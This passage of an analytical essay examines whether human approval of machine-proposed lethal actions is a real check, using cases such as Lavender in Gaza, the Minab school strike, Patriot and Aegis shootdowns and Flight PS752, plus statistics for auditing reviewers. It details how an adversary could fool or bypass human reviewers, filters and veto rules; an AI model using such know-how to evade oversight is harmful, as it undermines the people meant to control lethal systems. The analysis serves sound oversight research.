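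The hospital gate case is also harder because the van is real. In the three famous cases there were no missiles, so an independent sensor could show that the alarm was false by detecting nothing. At the gate, every camera and radar will confirm that the van is approaching fast, but the officer needs to know why. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, lists an event that is a closer match. On March 15, 1980, the Soviet Union launched four missiles from submarines as part of troop training, and the early path of one seemed to point toward the United States. The sensors had correctly detected a missile, and a few more minutes of tracking would show where it was going. More tracking would not show the officer why the van is approaching, because a frightened family would also keep driving toward the gate.

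The number of cases is also too small to show how reliable people are. Suppose the alarms of November 9, June 3, June 6 and September 26 were four independent tests, and people passed them all. Someone who failed half of such tests would still pass four in a row about 6 percent of the time:

*0.5⁴ = 0.0625*

This record is weaker evidence than it appears. The two June alarms had the same cause, so they are not independent cases. If a false alarm had started a nuclear war, there might be no historians left to record it. All of these alarms were also false, so they can't show whether a person would wrongly dismiss a warning of a real attack.

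People retell the story of a refusal that may have averted a disaster, but a routine approval seldom attracts attention unless someone involved talks. Amoroso and colleagues cite an account of such approvals from anonymous Israeli sources, who told the magazines +972 and Local Call about Lavender, an AI system that marked people in Gaza as targets. One source said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. If the allegation is true, people made many quick decisions under pressure to keep up with the system.

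## How can a real check be told from a rubber stamp?

The figure of 20 seconds per target comes from one Israeli officer, whom +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (April 2024) calls B. The article draws on six intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets in Gaza. B.'s only check was that the target was a man, which could expose some of the machine's mistakes because the targeted armed groups had no women in their military wings. He said he did dozens of these checks a day and felt he had "zero added value as a human".

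According to these officers, Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and at its peak it marked 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of its choices by hand and found 90 percent of them correct. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the evidence behind each name.

That sample tested the machine, not the officers. It implies that about one person in ten was on the list by mistake, and B.'s check could catch the error only if that person was a woman. A male civil defense worker, or a man using a phone that had once belonged to a militant, would still be approved as a target. B. also said that the army lowered the rating required for a strike when targets ran short, so the lists may have been less than 90 percent accurate on those days.

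The Israeli military (IDF, 2024) rejects this account. In an explanation it last updated in October 2026, it calls reports that its systems select targets autonomously "completely false". It says an analyst must examine each target independently, an authorized intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander then decides whether to strike. The IDF told the Guardian that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack.

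*Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), on the legal blog Opinio Juris, finds the two accounts partly compatible and treats what analysts did after the machine's initial assessment as the important question. The accounts conflict on that question. The IDF says its rules always require an independent examination, while the officers say the army did not require one for junior militants. Fortune (2024) could not verify what the unnamed officers said. The IDF's explanation describes its rules but gives no figures for how long analysts took or how often they rejected a target.

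### Human review in the Iran war

A similar dispute followed the American missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on February 28, 2026, the first day of the war. Counts of the children killed range from 120 to 168, according to SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* reports that within two weeks, more than 120 House Democrats wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask whether AI had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified it.

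The Pentagon says that people make the decisions. Hegseth told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions", according to Lyngaas in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands the American forces in the war, promised in a video quoted by DefenseScoop that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. He said in the same video that AI could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days.

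*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told a congressional hearing on September 16 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. The five witnesses listed in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* came from advocacy groups, research institutes and a university. As outsiders, they could better explain what an approval can prove in general than how the military had reviewed its targets. Their warning is compatible with the Pentagon's position, because a person can make every final decision and still approve whatever the machine proposes.

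The pace of the bombing doesn't show whether people really checked the targets. Cooper's predecessor said their command had built a system that could strike over a thousand targets every 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. Each review could have taken longer than that, since many people can work at once and can examine fixed targets in advance. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that former military leaders said reviewers would have looked over a target like the one in Minab in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. They were describing the usual procedure, not what happened that day.

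Later reports suggest that people had the information they needed to reject the target. An analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. The targeting systems also flagged some records as out of date. CNN's sources, cited by SAN, said senior commanders approved some strikes based on those records anyway, to save time.

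In September, Bloomberg reported on an internal Pentagon inquiry. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, officials said some staff had relied too heavily on AI, especially Palantir's Maven Smart System, and had expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. If so, they took the absence of a warning as evidence that the records were sound, which is a form of automation bias. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released the full inquiry by then, and the reporting does not show that AI chose the school by itself.

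How commanders responded to the warnings about old records is one test of their review. If they dropped most flagged targets and approved most others, their review was catching many outdated records, even though it failed at Minab. If they approved both equally often, the warnings made no difference, and the approval was a rubber stamp for this type of error. CNN's sources said only that commanders approved "some" flagged strikes, which fits either possibility.

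### What approval rates and review times can show

A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are approving automatically. If 99 percent of requests are sound, a perfect reviewer approves 99 percent of all requests, but so does someone who ignores the evidence and refuses one request in a hundred at random.

An approval rate is informative only if we know how many requests were sound. If Lavender's lists were 90 percent accurate, a perfect reviewer would have refused about one name in ten. An approval rate near 100 percent would then mean that reviewers missed nearly all the errors. Neither the officers' account in +972 Magazine nor the IDF's explanation gives the approval rate.

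A short review doesn't prove that the check was a rubber stamp, because sometimes one look is enough. In Salatino and colleagues' drone experiment, participants with four seconds to decide still held fire in nearly all the cases where they clearly should have. A long review can also be worthless, for example if the reviewer spends an hour reading three reports that all rely on the same outdated database.

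Review times can, however, rule out particular checks. Nobody can work through the raw intelligence on a person in 20 seconds, so if B.'s account is accurate, he did not do so, even if the rules required it.

### Sensitivity and the criterion

The measure of discrimination used earlier for the hurried officers is also called sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"). Signal detection theory pairs it with the criterion, which measures how far a reviewer leans toward yes or no.

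The theory assumes that each request gives the reviewer an impression of how much it looks like a real attack. Real attacks look more convincing on average, but some false alarms look more convincing than some real attacks. Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. The criterion is how convincing a request must look before she approves it, measured from the midpoint between the averages:

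*criterion = −½ × [z(share of real attacks approved) + z(share of false alarms approved)]*

*z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. A criterion of zero means no lean toward yes or no, and a negative criterion means a lean toward yes.

The table compares two invented officers who each review 1,000 requests, 990 of them sound.

| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| False requests refused | 90% | 30% |
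| Sound requests refused | 10% | 5% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| Criterion | 0 | −1.1 |
| Overall approval rate | 89% | 95% |
| Wrongful approvals | 1 | 7 |
| Wrongful refusals | 99 | about 50 |

Officer B wrongly approves seven times as many requests, but her overall approval rate is only about five and a half percentage points higher. Almost all of that difference comes from sound requests that Officer A refused. A supervisor who saw only the approval rates would learn very little about which officer could recognize a false request.

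Officer A may not be the better choice as she stands, because she also refuses about 50 more real attacks. But because her sensitivity is higher, she could improve by changing her criterion. If she refused only 5 percent of sound requests, as Officer B does, she would still refuse about 82 percent of false ones. Officer B could match Officer A's current 90 percent only by refusing about 56 percent of real attacks. To do better, Officer B needs stronger evidence or more time to examine it.

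These calculations assume that impressions of real and false requests vary equally, which may not be true. Sensitivity also depends on the cases, so an officer might score 2.6 on lost drivers and delivery trucks but close to zero on vans that an enemy has made to look like car bombs.

An ordinary log isn't enough to calculate either measure, because it doesn't record which requests were sound. Firing the gun may destroy the evidence. If the officer refuses and the van turns away, people may never find out whether it was carrying a bomb.

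### Planting false cases

Testers can get around this problem by sending the officer requests they know to be false, in the same format as the others, and counting how many she approves. Suppose she refuses every one. The number she must refuse in a row depends on the miss rate the hospital wants to rule out, a miss being a false request that she approves. An officer who misses 10 percent of false requests has a 0.9 chance of catching each one, so her chances of catching 28 or 29 in a row are

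0.9²⁸ = 0.052

0.9²⁹ = 0.047

The chance first falls below 5 percent at 29, so a run of 29 shows with 95 percent confidence that her miss rate is below 10 percent. The other figures below come from the same calculation.

| Miss rate to rule out | False requests she must catch in a row |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

A hospital that claims its officer stops nine of every ten false requests needs about 29 successes in a row to support the claim, and one that claims 99 in 100 needs about 299. If she misses one, she has to catch 45 out of 46 to support the nine-in-ten claim. A single miss doesn't prove that she is bad at the job, because an officer who misses only 2 percent of false requests would still miss at least one of 29 about 44 percent of the time.

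The testers must plant valid requests too, since an officer who refuses everything would pass a test made up only of false ones. They also need to count unanswered requests separately from refusals. Under an approval rule, the gun does not fire if a false request goes unread, and a careless scorer would record that as a successful refusal.

### Testing at the speed of an attack

An officer can't complete a call to the checkpoint in sixty seconds, so passing 29 tests with ten minutes to make that call provides little evidence of how she will do at the faster pace. A hospital that wants to rely on her at both speeds has to test her at both. If it also wants to rely on her during a flood of requests, the testers should hide the false case among dozens of others and sometimes put it last.

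The choice of cases matters just as much. Recall the officers who wrongly approved eight of 1,000 false requests in drills, all of them among the ten in which a speeding van matched an intelligence warning. If testers drew 29 false requests at random from the same mix, the officers' chance of catching them all would be

0.992²⁹ = 0.79

The officers would probably pass the test, even though they approve 80 percent of the cases an enemy would choose. The testers should therefore act as the enemy and look for cases that fool the officers. Once they find a type that works, they need about 29 varied examples of it, because an officer who has seen the same trick several times may recognize it.

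Each false case must also contain something that could reveal the truth, such as children visible on a camera or a checkpoint guard who has spoken to the driver. If every source supports the lie, even an excellent reviewer will approve the request. That result would show that the hospital needs another source of evidence, but it would be of little use in judging the officer.

### The risks of testing during live operations

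Officers may be more careful in an announced drill than on a quiet night shift, so the most realistic test is one they don't know about. Frequent tests also make false requests less rare, which can make officers better at spotting them. But secretly planting a false request in a live system is dangerous.

At worst, she approves it and the gun fires. Testers can block the firing command, but someone could forget to turn the block on, or leave it on when a real bomber arrives. Test data can also reach live systems by mistake, as it did in November 1979, when an exercise attack appeared on live American warning displays.

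Tests also take up the officer's time. In the earlier queue model, with one real request every two minutes and reviews that average one minute, she answers 63 percent of requests within two minutes. Adding one planted request every ten minutes cuts that to 55 percent, so the tests would cause some of the late answers they were supposed to measure.

A hospital can avoid much of this danger by running most tests on a copy of the system that isn't connected to the gun, while another officer guards the gate. It should also protect the results, since a list of cases that fooled its officers would be very useful to an enemy. If the hospital also runs secret tests on the live system, the officers will eventually find out. An officer who thinks a request may be a test could then approve it casually, because she expects the gun won't fire.

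## Which measures make human review harder to defeat?

If tests show that an attacker can fool the hospital's officer, the hospital can train her differently, improve her screen, send her fewer requests, add a second officer or give her more time. Each measure helps against some attacks, but several make other attacks easier.

### Training and doctrine

After Patriot crews shot down two friendly jets in 2003, the Army asked a team from its research laboratory to find out why. Hawley describes the reforms that followed in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). The team wanted crews to have real control over each shot and enough expertise to use it.

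The first change was a control setting called Weapon Safe, which prevents Patriot from engaging a target until the operators explicitly consent. After the friendly-fire losses, some units routinely put their launchers on standby to prevent automatic shots and get a second look at each target. Weapon Safe doesn't help operators recognize a false target, though, so an enemy who can produce a convincing one can still get them to approve the shot.

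To address that weakness, the Defense Science Board wanted crews to practice on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises", according to *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006). The paper distinguishes the routine expertise crews need when the equipment works from the adaptive expertise they need when it doesn't. Crews have to master the routine skills before they can develop the adaptive ones.

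The laboratory team and the Army's air defense school tested a new course with soldiers from an operational Patriot unit. Expert operators taught it through deliberate practice, meaning repeated work on particular skills with feedback. Hawley reports positive results but gives no error rates. The Army then let units buy more training equipment but largely ignored the teaching method, which the team considered the most important part. Soldiers also changed jobs too often to develop expertise, which Hawley says takes several years.

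The Patriot program offers a plausible diagnosis and one encouraging trial, but no evidence that retrained crews make fewer mistakes in combat. An enemy would look for situations the course leaves out. Trainers would also have to keep inventing new surprises, since crews soon learn the old ones.

Doctrine can matter as much as training. Kahn and colleagues compare the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*. Both systems can identify aircraft, recommend targets and fire without human input. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default. On Aegis ships, several sailors help identify each aircraft, and they can do it by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode.

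A 1991 Navy training manual warned crews that their identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment might be faulty and told them to get as many friendly aircraft as possible to look at a suspicious contact. But if time was short and no correct reply came, the crew "must assume that the contact is an enemy". Crews trained this way may distrust the equipment and still fire on a friend. An enemy can cause this by shortening the time available or blocking the reply.

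Kahn and colleagues conclude that neither service's approach is fail-safe. Their paper came out in November 2024, a month before the USS Gettysburg, which also uses Aegis, shot down a Super Hornet. The comparison can't show which doctrine is safer, because the two systems face different threats and it includes no count of the friendly aircraft that crews correctly left alone.

After the Gettysburg shootdown, the Navy started 15 training initiatives and spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, according to TWZ. Officials found that the IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet. Fixing it gives crews back a source of evidence that doesn't depend on how an aircraft is flying, though an enemy may be able to jam IFF. The officials gave no figures on whether crews now identify aircraft more accurately.

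### A better screen

The Vincennes shootdown led the Navy to fund a research program called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) describes a first experiment with the displays that ships already had. Six pairs of experienced officers, one playing the captain and the other the officer who directs the ship's weapons, worked through four 25-minute scenarios, each with 11 to 14 important contacts among many others.

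The teams averaged 14 errors serious enough to risk lives or major political embarrassment, and took only half the actions their rules of engagement required. Most of the errors were failures to act. Hutchins and colleagues blame the limits of memory and attention.

The researchers then built a display that reduced how much officers had to remember but left the decisions to them. It plotted each aircraft's altitude and distance over time, along with the range of its weapons and the ship's. Another panel listed the evidence for and against the current assessment, and the assumptions behind it. A later version added an arrow showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, much as Jaffe had wanted for the original Aegis.

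Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, tested the first version of the system with eight expert teams. Each team did two scenarios with its usual displays and two with the system added. The scenarios were crowded and ambiguous, and left little time.

With the new display, teams identified significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario, though not near the end, when the threats may have been obvious anyway. They were more likely to defend themselves in time against an imminent threat, and they spent less time asking each other for basic data. The number of aircraft they warned or targeted with radar did not change.

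Improvements like these would mainly prevent wrongful refusals at the gate. Morrison and colleagues did not report whether the display prevented wrongful shots. The officers thought the panel listing evidence for and against would help them avoid firing on friendly or neutral aircraft, but that was their opinion. They used the quick-look panels more, and found the evidence panel most helpful when they had time to read it. The evidence panel may be the most likely to save the family, but it might also be the least helpful to an officer with only sixty seconds to decide.

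The scenarios followed a script, so no opponent was adapting to the display. If an enemy planted false data, the display would present it clearly and quickly. Designers could reduce that risk by showing where each piece of evidence came from, so that three reports based on the same radio chatter would count as one. Explanations without that information could simply make the officer trust the machine more, as they seem to have done for the Israeli personnel.

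Displays can also improve training. Johnston, Paris and Smith, in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, write that TADMUS training and the TADMUS display had each improved performance on their own. They planned to combine the two by having instructors replay a scenario and pause it at the hardest moments. One such moment comes when a possibly hostile aircraft is close enough to fire but still inside its own country's airspace, where the rules don't yet allow a warning. Crews can use the pause to agree on what they would do, which saves time when the situation arises.

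### Fewer alerts

The simplest response to a flood of alerts is to send the officer fewer requests. Industrial engineers do this through alarm rationalization, in which they review every alarm and remove or change those that need no response. This can greatly reduce the load when a few sources cause most of it, as at the petrochemical plant where nine alarms produced 85 percent of the activity.

In the earlier queue model, an officer who gets 0.9 requests a minute answers only 18 percent within two minutes. If the hospital filters out 85 percent of the requests, such as those caused by delivery trucks with known license plates, she answers 82 percent of the rest in time.

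That gain could be worth having even if the filter sometimes hid a real attack. If it hid 5 percent of them at random, she would still answer about 78 percent of real attacks in time:

*0.95 × 0.82 = 0.78*

But an enemy who learned the rule would steal a delivery truck, and she would never receive the request. The hospital could send her a random 5 percent of the filtered cases, which would add only about one request every 26 minutes. The sample might reveal that someone was exploiting the filter, but it would miss 19 of every 20 stolen trucks.

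Experiments support reducing false alarms, but they don't support any particular filter. Colcombe found that when an alerting system gave more false alarms, people did worse at the tracking and memory tasks they were doing at the same time. False alarms still hurt performance when the alerts also showed how likely the danger was. Labeling half the officer's requests "possible attack" would therefore be a poor substitute for sending fewer requests.

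Making a system quieter also carries a risk. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* distinguishes compliance with an alarm from reliance, which is assuming that silence means all is well. People rely less on silence when the system misses more real events, which is useful if they notice the misses. At a hospital that nobody has attacked, the filter has had no real attack to miss, so the officer could keep relying on its silence until the stolen truck arrived.

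Grouping suits alarms that share a cause, but each of forty vehicles still needs its own decision. If the officer can approve them as a group, an enemy can get the family's van approved as a target by getting it into the group. She could safely use the group to see that a flood of alarms was under way, provided she had to approve each shot separately.

Limiting the number of requests gives the reviewer time to examine those she receives, but it also keeps others from reaching her. If ten requests arrive each minute and the system passes on one every two minutes, she never sees 95 percent of them. If the system takes requests in order of arrival, the enemy can use up every place with requests about harmless cars. The system therefore needs a rule for choosing the most important requests, but the enemy can then imitate the kind it selects.

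### Teaching people to question the machine

Filters and displays don't help if the officer approves whatever reaches her. A doctoral experiment on military cyber-intelligence compared three ways to make people defer less to AI. Its 156 participants worked with intercepted signals, imagery or public sources. Some practiced challenging the AI's conclusion (adversarial questioning), some thought up alternative scenarios, some used aids for reasoning about probability, and a control group did none of these.

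Adversarial questioning worked best, raising accuracy by 13 percentage points over the control group. It helped most when the evidence was ambiguous, which is encouraging for the gate because an enemy would deliberately make the evidence ambiguous. But the result comes from a single experiment on intelligence analysis, where wrong answers don't cause immediate deaths.

Skitka found that students followed fewer wrong instructions after learning about automation bias, but not after being ordered to verify everything. People may need to know what the mistake looks like before they can avoid it. Even the trained students followed many wrong instructions.

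Neither result shows how much questioning the officer can still do under a ten-second deadline. An enemy could respond by leaving her no time for it. She could prepare a single question that a glance might answer, such as "What would I see if this were a family?"

A different enemy could benefit from her doubts, because they might make her dismiss a real attack. Skitka's count of wrong instructions doesn't show whether the trained students also rejected more correct ones. A hospital that adopts this training should measure both kinds of error before and after the training.

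### A second reviewer

Two people seem safer than one. If each officer misses 30 percent of false requests, and the gun fires only if both approve, the chance that both miss the same one is

*0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09*

That is 9 percent, but only if their errors are independent. If both look at the same misleading display and draw the same conclusion, they still miss 30 percent. For cases in between, the calculation is

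*chance that both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)*

Here *m* is each officer's miss rate and *r* is the correlation between their errors.

| Correlation between errors | False requests that both approve |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 9% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% |
| 1 (always the same) | 30% |

An enemy will look for a case that fools both officers for the same reason, which pushes the correlation toward 1. Skitka found no measurable benefit from a second crew member even without an enemy. But her experiment didn't test two independent approvals, because only one student in each pair pressed the buttons. The other helped monitor the screen and did multiplication problems. Skitka also cites research on social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group. In one experiment, people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

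The second officer should therefore see something that the first can't. A guard at the checkpoint who looks through the van's window can add more than a colleague at the next desk. The same doctoral research included 50 exercises in which a red team attacked and a blue team defended. Analysts alone detected 46 percent of the attacks and the AI alone 39 percent, but together they detected 71 percent. If their misses had been independent, we would expect about 67 percent:

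*1 − (0.54 × 0.61) = 0.67*

The people and the AI seem to have made different mistakes, even when someone was trying to deceive them. These were cyberattacks, though, and a human-AI pair that catches more attacks may also raise more false alarms.

An enemy may try to cut off the independent source instead of fooling it. In an experiment on jamming and deception in a simulated air-defense command post, participants relied mainly on whichever source was most up to date. They did worst when the experimenters jammed that source and put false information into the most precise one, yet their confidence did not fall. Jamming the checkpoint's telephone would leave the officer at the gate with only the planted story, so she needs to know that a dead line may be part of the attack.

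A second approval also makes wrongful refusals more likely. If each officer independently refuses approval in 10 percent of real attacks, at least one of them will refuse in 19 percent, and one refusal prevents the gun from firing.

During a flood, a second officer can check the first officer's decisions or take half her requests, but not both. At 0.9 requests a minute, two officers who split the requests at random answer each one in 1.8 minutes on average. If both must review every request, the average is at least 10 minutes.

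### Buying time

The hospital can also give the officer longer to decide by moving its sensors farther out or slowing the traffic. She needed up to three minutes to handle an alarm and telephone the checkpoint, and the system's delays add eight seconds. A van moving at 60 kilometers an hour covers 3.1 kilometers in that time. If barriers make every driver weave through at 20 kilometers an hour, the van covers only about one kilometer, so slowing the traffic needs much less land.

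A barrier that can stop a truck at a safe distance helps more. The exception covers only attacks that nothing short of gunfire will stop, so a closed barrier removes most of the reason to shoot. It also makes a mistaken refusal less dangerous, so the officer can refuse when she is unsure.

Experienced commanders already use many of their decisions to improve their position before they commit themselves. Hutchins and colleagues cite an analysis of 14 real incidents involving Aegis cruisers, in which officers made 80 decisions about what to do.

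| Purpose of the decision | Number |
|---|---|
| Reach a better tactical position | 24 |
| Manage resources | 22 |
| Settle on a final course of action | 20 |
| Get more information | 14 |

Only a quarter of the decisions were meant to be final. The hospital's officer can make only final decisions if her screen offers just "approve" and "refuse". The designer could add buttons that close the barrier, sound a siren or turn on floodlights, for her to use before she decides whether the van is part of an attack.

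A warning also helps show whether the driver is a threat, since someone who stops is probably not a bomber. Someone who keeps going may be a bomber or may not have understood the warning, as the unanswered calls to Flight 655 showed. An enemy who frightened the family into driving fast could also have told them to ignore the siren.

Other attackers would try to start inside the defended distance, for example in a vehicle parked there days earlier. A barrier also creates a line of waiting people, who may become the target. More road can't protect the hospital against drones, because drones fly over the road.

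### Which measures have the best evidence?

The ranking below is a judgment of how well the evidence supports each measure for an officer under attack. It gives the most weight to tests against real opponents, then to controlled experiments.

| Rank | Measure | Best evidence | Deliberate opponent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requiring a fact from outside the system | Number matching stopped floods of login prompts | Yes, real attackers |
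| 2 | Buying time | People with longer to decide caught more of a machine's errors | No |
| 3 | Training people to question the machine | Two experiments, one with students | Not shown |
| 4 | A better display | Eight expert Navy teams reacted sooner to threats | No, scripted scenarios |
| 5 | Fewer alerts | False alarms hurt performance on other tasks | No |
| 6 | General retraining after an accident | One positive Patriot trial without published error rates | No |
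| 7 | A second reviewer at the same screen | No measurable benefit among students | No |

The top two rankings are debatable. Number matching was used to protect accounts rather than lives, and Microsoft tested it together with another change. The red-team exercises give some further support for combining different sources, but they did not test requiring an outside fact before approval. Buying time ranks second partly because distance and speed are easy to measure. Experiments on haste have produced conflicting results about how much a few extra seconds help when the machine's errors are obvious.

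A hospital might redesign the screen before it builds a barrier, because the redesign could take weeks and the barrier months. The first two measures depend on each other, since a fact from the checkpoint is useful only if the officer has time to get it.

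## What should a machine do when no person can judge in time?

On January 8, 2020, an Iranian missile unit hit Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 less than three minutes after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. By Iran's account, the operator reported the target to his coordination center, got no answer and fired without the approval he needed. Designers of a machine that asks for permission likewise have to decide what it does when nobody replies.

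### Flight PS752

About four hours earlier, Iran had launched ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops. It expected a counterattack, so it put its air defenses on their highest alert and placed missile units near Tehran's international airport, but it left the airspace over the city open. The times below come from the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), which takes most of them from Iran's own investigation.

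| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:12 | The airliner takes off |
| 06:13:56 | The missile unit detects it, and the operator takes it for a threat |
| 06:14:19 | He sends its details to the coordination center, which never receives them |
| 06:14:39 | He fires the first missile |
| 06:15:09 | He fires the second |
| 06:18:23 | The airliner crashes |

The crew had moved the unit and failed to realign it with north. Iran's final report put the error at 105 degrees, and an earlier one put it at 107, according to Binnie in *Misaligned Iranian air defence system shot down Ukrainian airliner*. An airliner climbing out of the airport to the southeast therefore seemed to be approaching from the southwest, the direction of Iraq, and the operator thought it was a cruise missile.

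A standing order required him to hold fire until the coordination center authorized a shot. Binnie notes that the center had cleared the flight for takeoff about four minutes earlier, so if the message had arrived, someone there might have realized that the unit was misaligned.

An Iranian general said the operator had ten seconds to decide. Iran's own timeline shows 43 seconds between detection and launch, 20 of them after the operator sent his message. That is still little time to check anything, but the order to hold fire had no time limit. He felt he had to act because he believed a missile was coming.

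The Canadian team, a group of government officials with access to classified intelligence, accepted parts of this account. It found the evidence consistent with a misaligned unit and knew of nothing that contradicted the claim that the operator fired without approval. But it could not confirm that he tried to send the message.

The Canadians' main objection is that Iran blamed the operator and left out his commanders. Iran's investigators treated the military's actions as outside their remit, so their report gives no real account of how the crew was trained or supervised. Four other flights had left the airport after the time at which Iran says the crew moved the unit. Each would have appeared to come from the wrong direction, and the Canadians think the unit's commanders very likely missed several chances to notice the problem.

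Canada was not a neutral investigator, since 55 of the dead were its citizens and it was seeking reparations. There is more reason to doubt Iran, whose officials denied for three days that a missile had hit the plane. Bulldozers also cleared wreckage from the site before foreign investigators could examine it.

Nobody outside Iran knows why the center didn't answer. The general mentioned a clogged network or jamming. The Canadians found no evidence of jamming but thought overload was plausible, either because the network lacked capacity or because the staff had more messages than they could process. Such an overload would have come from the Iranian air defenses' own messages rather than from an enemy attack.

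Iran's hold-fire default was only an order, so the launcher could still fire without the center's consent. A lock that only the center could open would have saved the airliner, but it would also have left the unit unable to fire at a real cruise missile whenever the network failed.

### Four defaults

The guard system at the hospital gate also needs a default for when the officer can't judge in time. She may be busy with another request, the link to her may be down, or the van may be only nine seconds away when it turns out of a side street. The designer has four main options.

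| Default | If the bomb is real | If the van holds a family | Who gains by cutting the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | Patients die | The family lives | The bomber |
| Act within limits set in advance | The gun fires if the vehicle fits the limits | The family dies if the van fits them | Whoever can imitate or avoid the limits |
| Act unless vetoed | The gun fires | The family dies | Whoever staged the attack |
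| Take only non-lethal steps | A barrier may stop the truck | A barrier stops the van | The bomber, if he can get past the barrier |

**Holding fire** is the natural default for a machine designed to protect life. It guarantees that the gun never kills anyone without a person's approval, but a bomber benefits as much when nobody answers the machine's request to fire as when someone refuses it.

**Limits set in advance** already govern some weapons. In War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, Summers points out that automated air defenses can complete an engagement without a person, but only within a narrow range of conditions that people set beforehand. At the gate, the limits might allow a shot only at a vehicle that has broken through a barrier and is still heading for the wards, which would prevent shots at most lost drivers.

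But these limits work only if the sensors applying them are accurate. Suppose Iran had automated its missile unit and allowed it to fire only at cruise missiles coming from the direction of Iraq. Flight PS752 could still have met those conditions, because it seemed to be coming from that direction and the operator had mistaken it for a missile. A safer rule would also block automatic fire until the unit had checked its alignment against something known, such as airliners leaving on schedule.

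**Non-lethal steps**, such as closing a barrier, can still cause harm. An enemy could stage repeated alarms to keep the barrier closed and the ambulances outside. But the officer can reopen the barrier once she learns the van is harmless.

### The trouble with a veto

A veto rule seems to offer both speed and supervision. Its weakness is that the person must decide when to step in.

Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), studied this problem in air traffic control. Planners at the time wanted pilots to choose their own routes and controllers to step in only when something went wrong. Dekker and Woods showed four working controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher a picture of a future radar screen and gave them an emergency to solve. Two streams of traffic were about to cross when one aircraft lost its radio and stopped reporting its altitude, just after its crew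 had announced a climb.

The group saw a problem with each intervention it considered. One of them said that taking control of every incoming aircraft would cause "a mad scramble". If every pilot reported each maneuver in advance, the controllers would have too many messages to handle. Taking control of only the nearest aircraft would mix controlled and uncontrolled traffic in the same airspace. They couldn't give the other pilots a useful warning without knowing what the silent aircraft would do. Eventually one controller asked whether they had to do anything.

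A supervisor faces what Dekker and Woods call a double bind. If she intervenes early, she has too little evidence to justify it, but if she waits for the evidence, she may have too little time left to do any good.

An alarm that tells the supervisor when to intervene does not solve the problem, because someone has to set its threshold. An early alarm may mean little, and a late one makes her take over in the middle of a crisis. Dekker and Woods would rather have the machine continuously report how much difficulty it is having, so that she can follow a problem as it develops.

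The study had only six participants and no comparison with an approval rule, so it can't show how often supervisors fail. But the group could not agree even without a time limit, so time pressure was not the only problem.

Stopping a gun is simpler than rerouting two streams of aircraft, because the officer has one button to press. She could veto the shot as soon as the van appears and lift the veto if she becomes convinced the attack is real. But doing this every time would turn the veto rule into an approval rule, and if her commanders chose the veto rule for its speed, they would probably discourage it.

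She would also have trouble learning from experience, because she may never find out whether an early veto was right. Dekker and Woods expected controllers to intervene early for a while after a close call, then gradually go back to waiting.

### American policy on a lost link

The current public text of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), has no separate rule for a weapon that loses contact with its operator. It deals with the problem indirectly, by listing jamming and "communications degradation" among the causes of failure and requiring designers to reduce the probability and consequences of failures.

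It also requires a weapon to complete its attack within a time, an area and other limits that match what its commander and operator intended. If the weapon can't do that, it must stop or get more input from the operator before continuing. If the link is down, it can't get that input and must stop. But a weapon that can still stay within those limits may continue without the link.

The directive also does not require a weapon to hold fire whenever there is doubt. It says that minimizing failures does not mean achieving "the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets".

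Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. The directive exempts from this review weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people aboard against very fast or very numerous attacks, provided that an operator can step in and the targets are equipment, not people. The Pentagon therefore relaxes its review for the conditions in which an operator has the least chance to step in usefully. This is reasonable because an incoming rocket leaves almost no time and carries nobody. The exemption is riskier when the machine mistakes an aircraft with a crew for a missile, as Patriot did with the British Tornado.

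If the American military ran the hospital's guard system, the system's default could change how the directive classified it. A gun that never fires without the officer's approval is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. If the designer sets the gun to fire when nobody answers, it can select and attack a target by itself, and it needs that review unless an exemption applies. The exemption for materiel would be hard to claim because the van has a driver.

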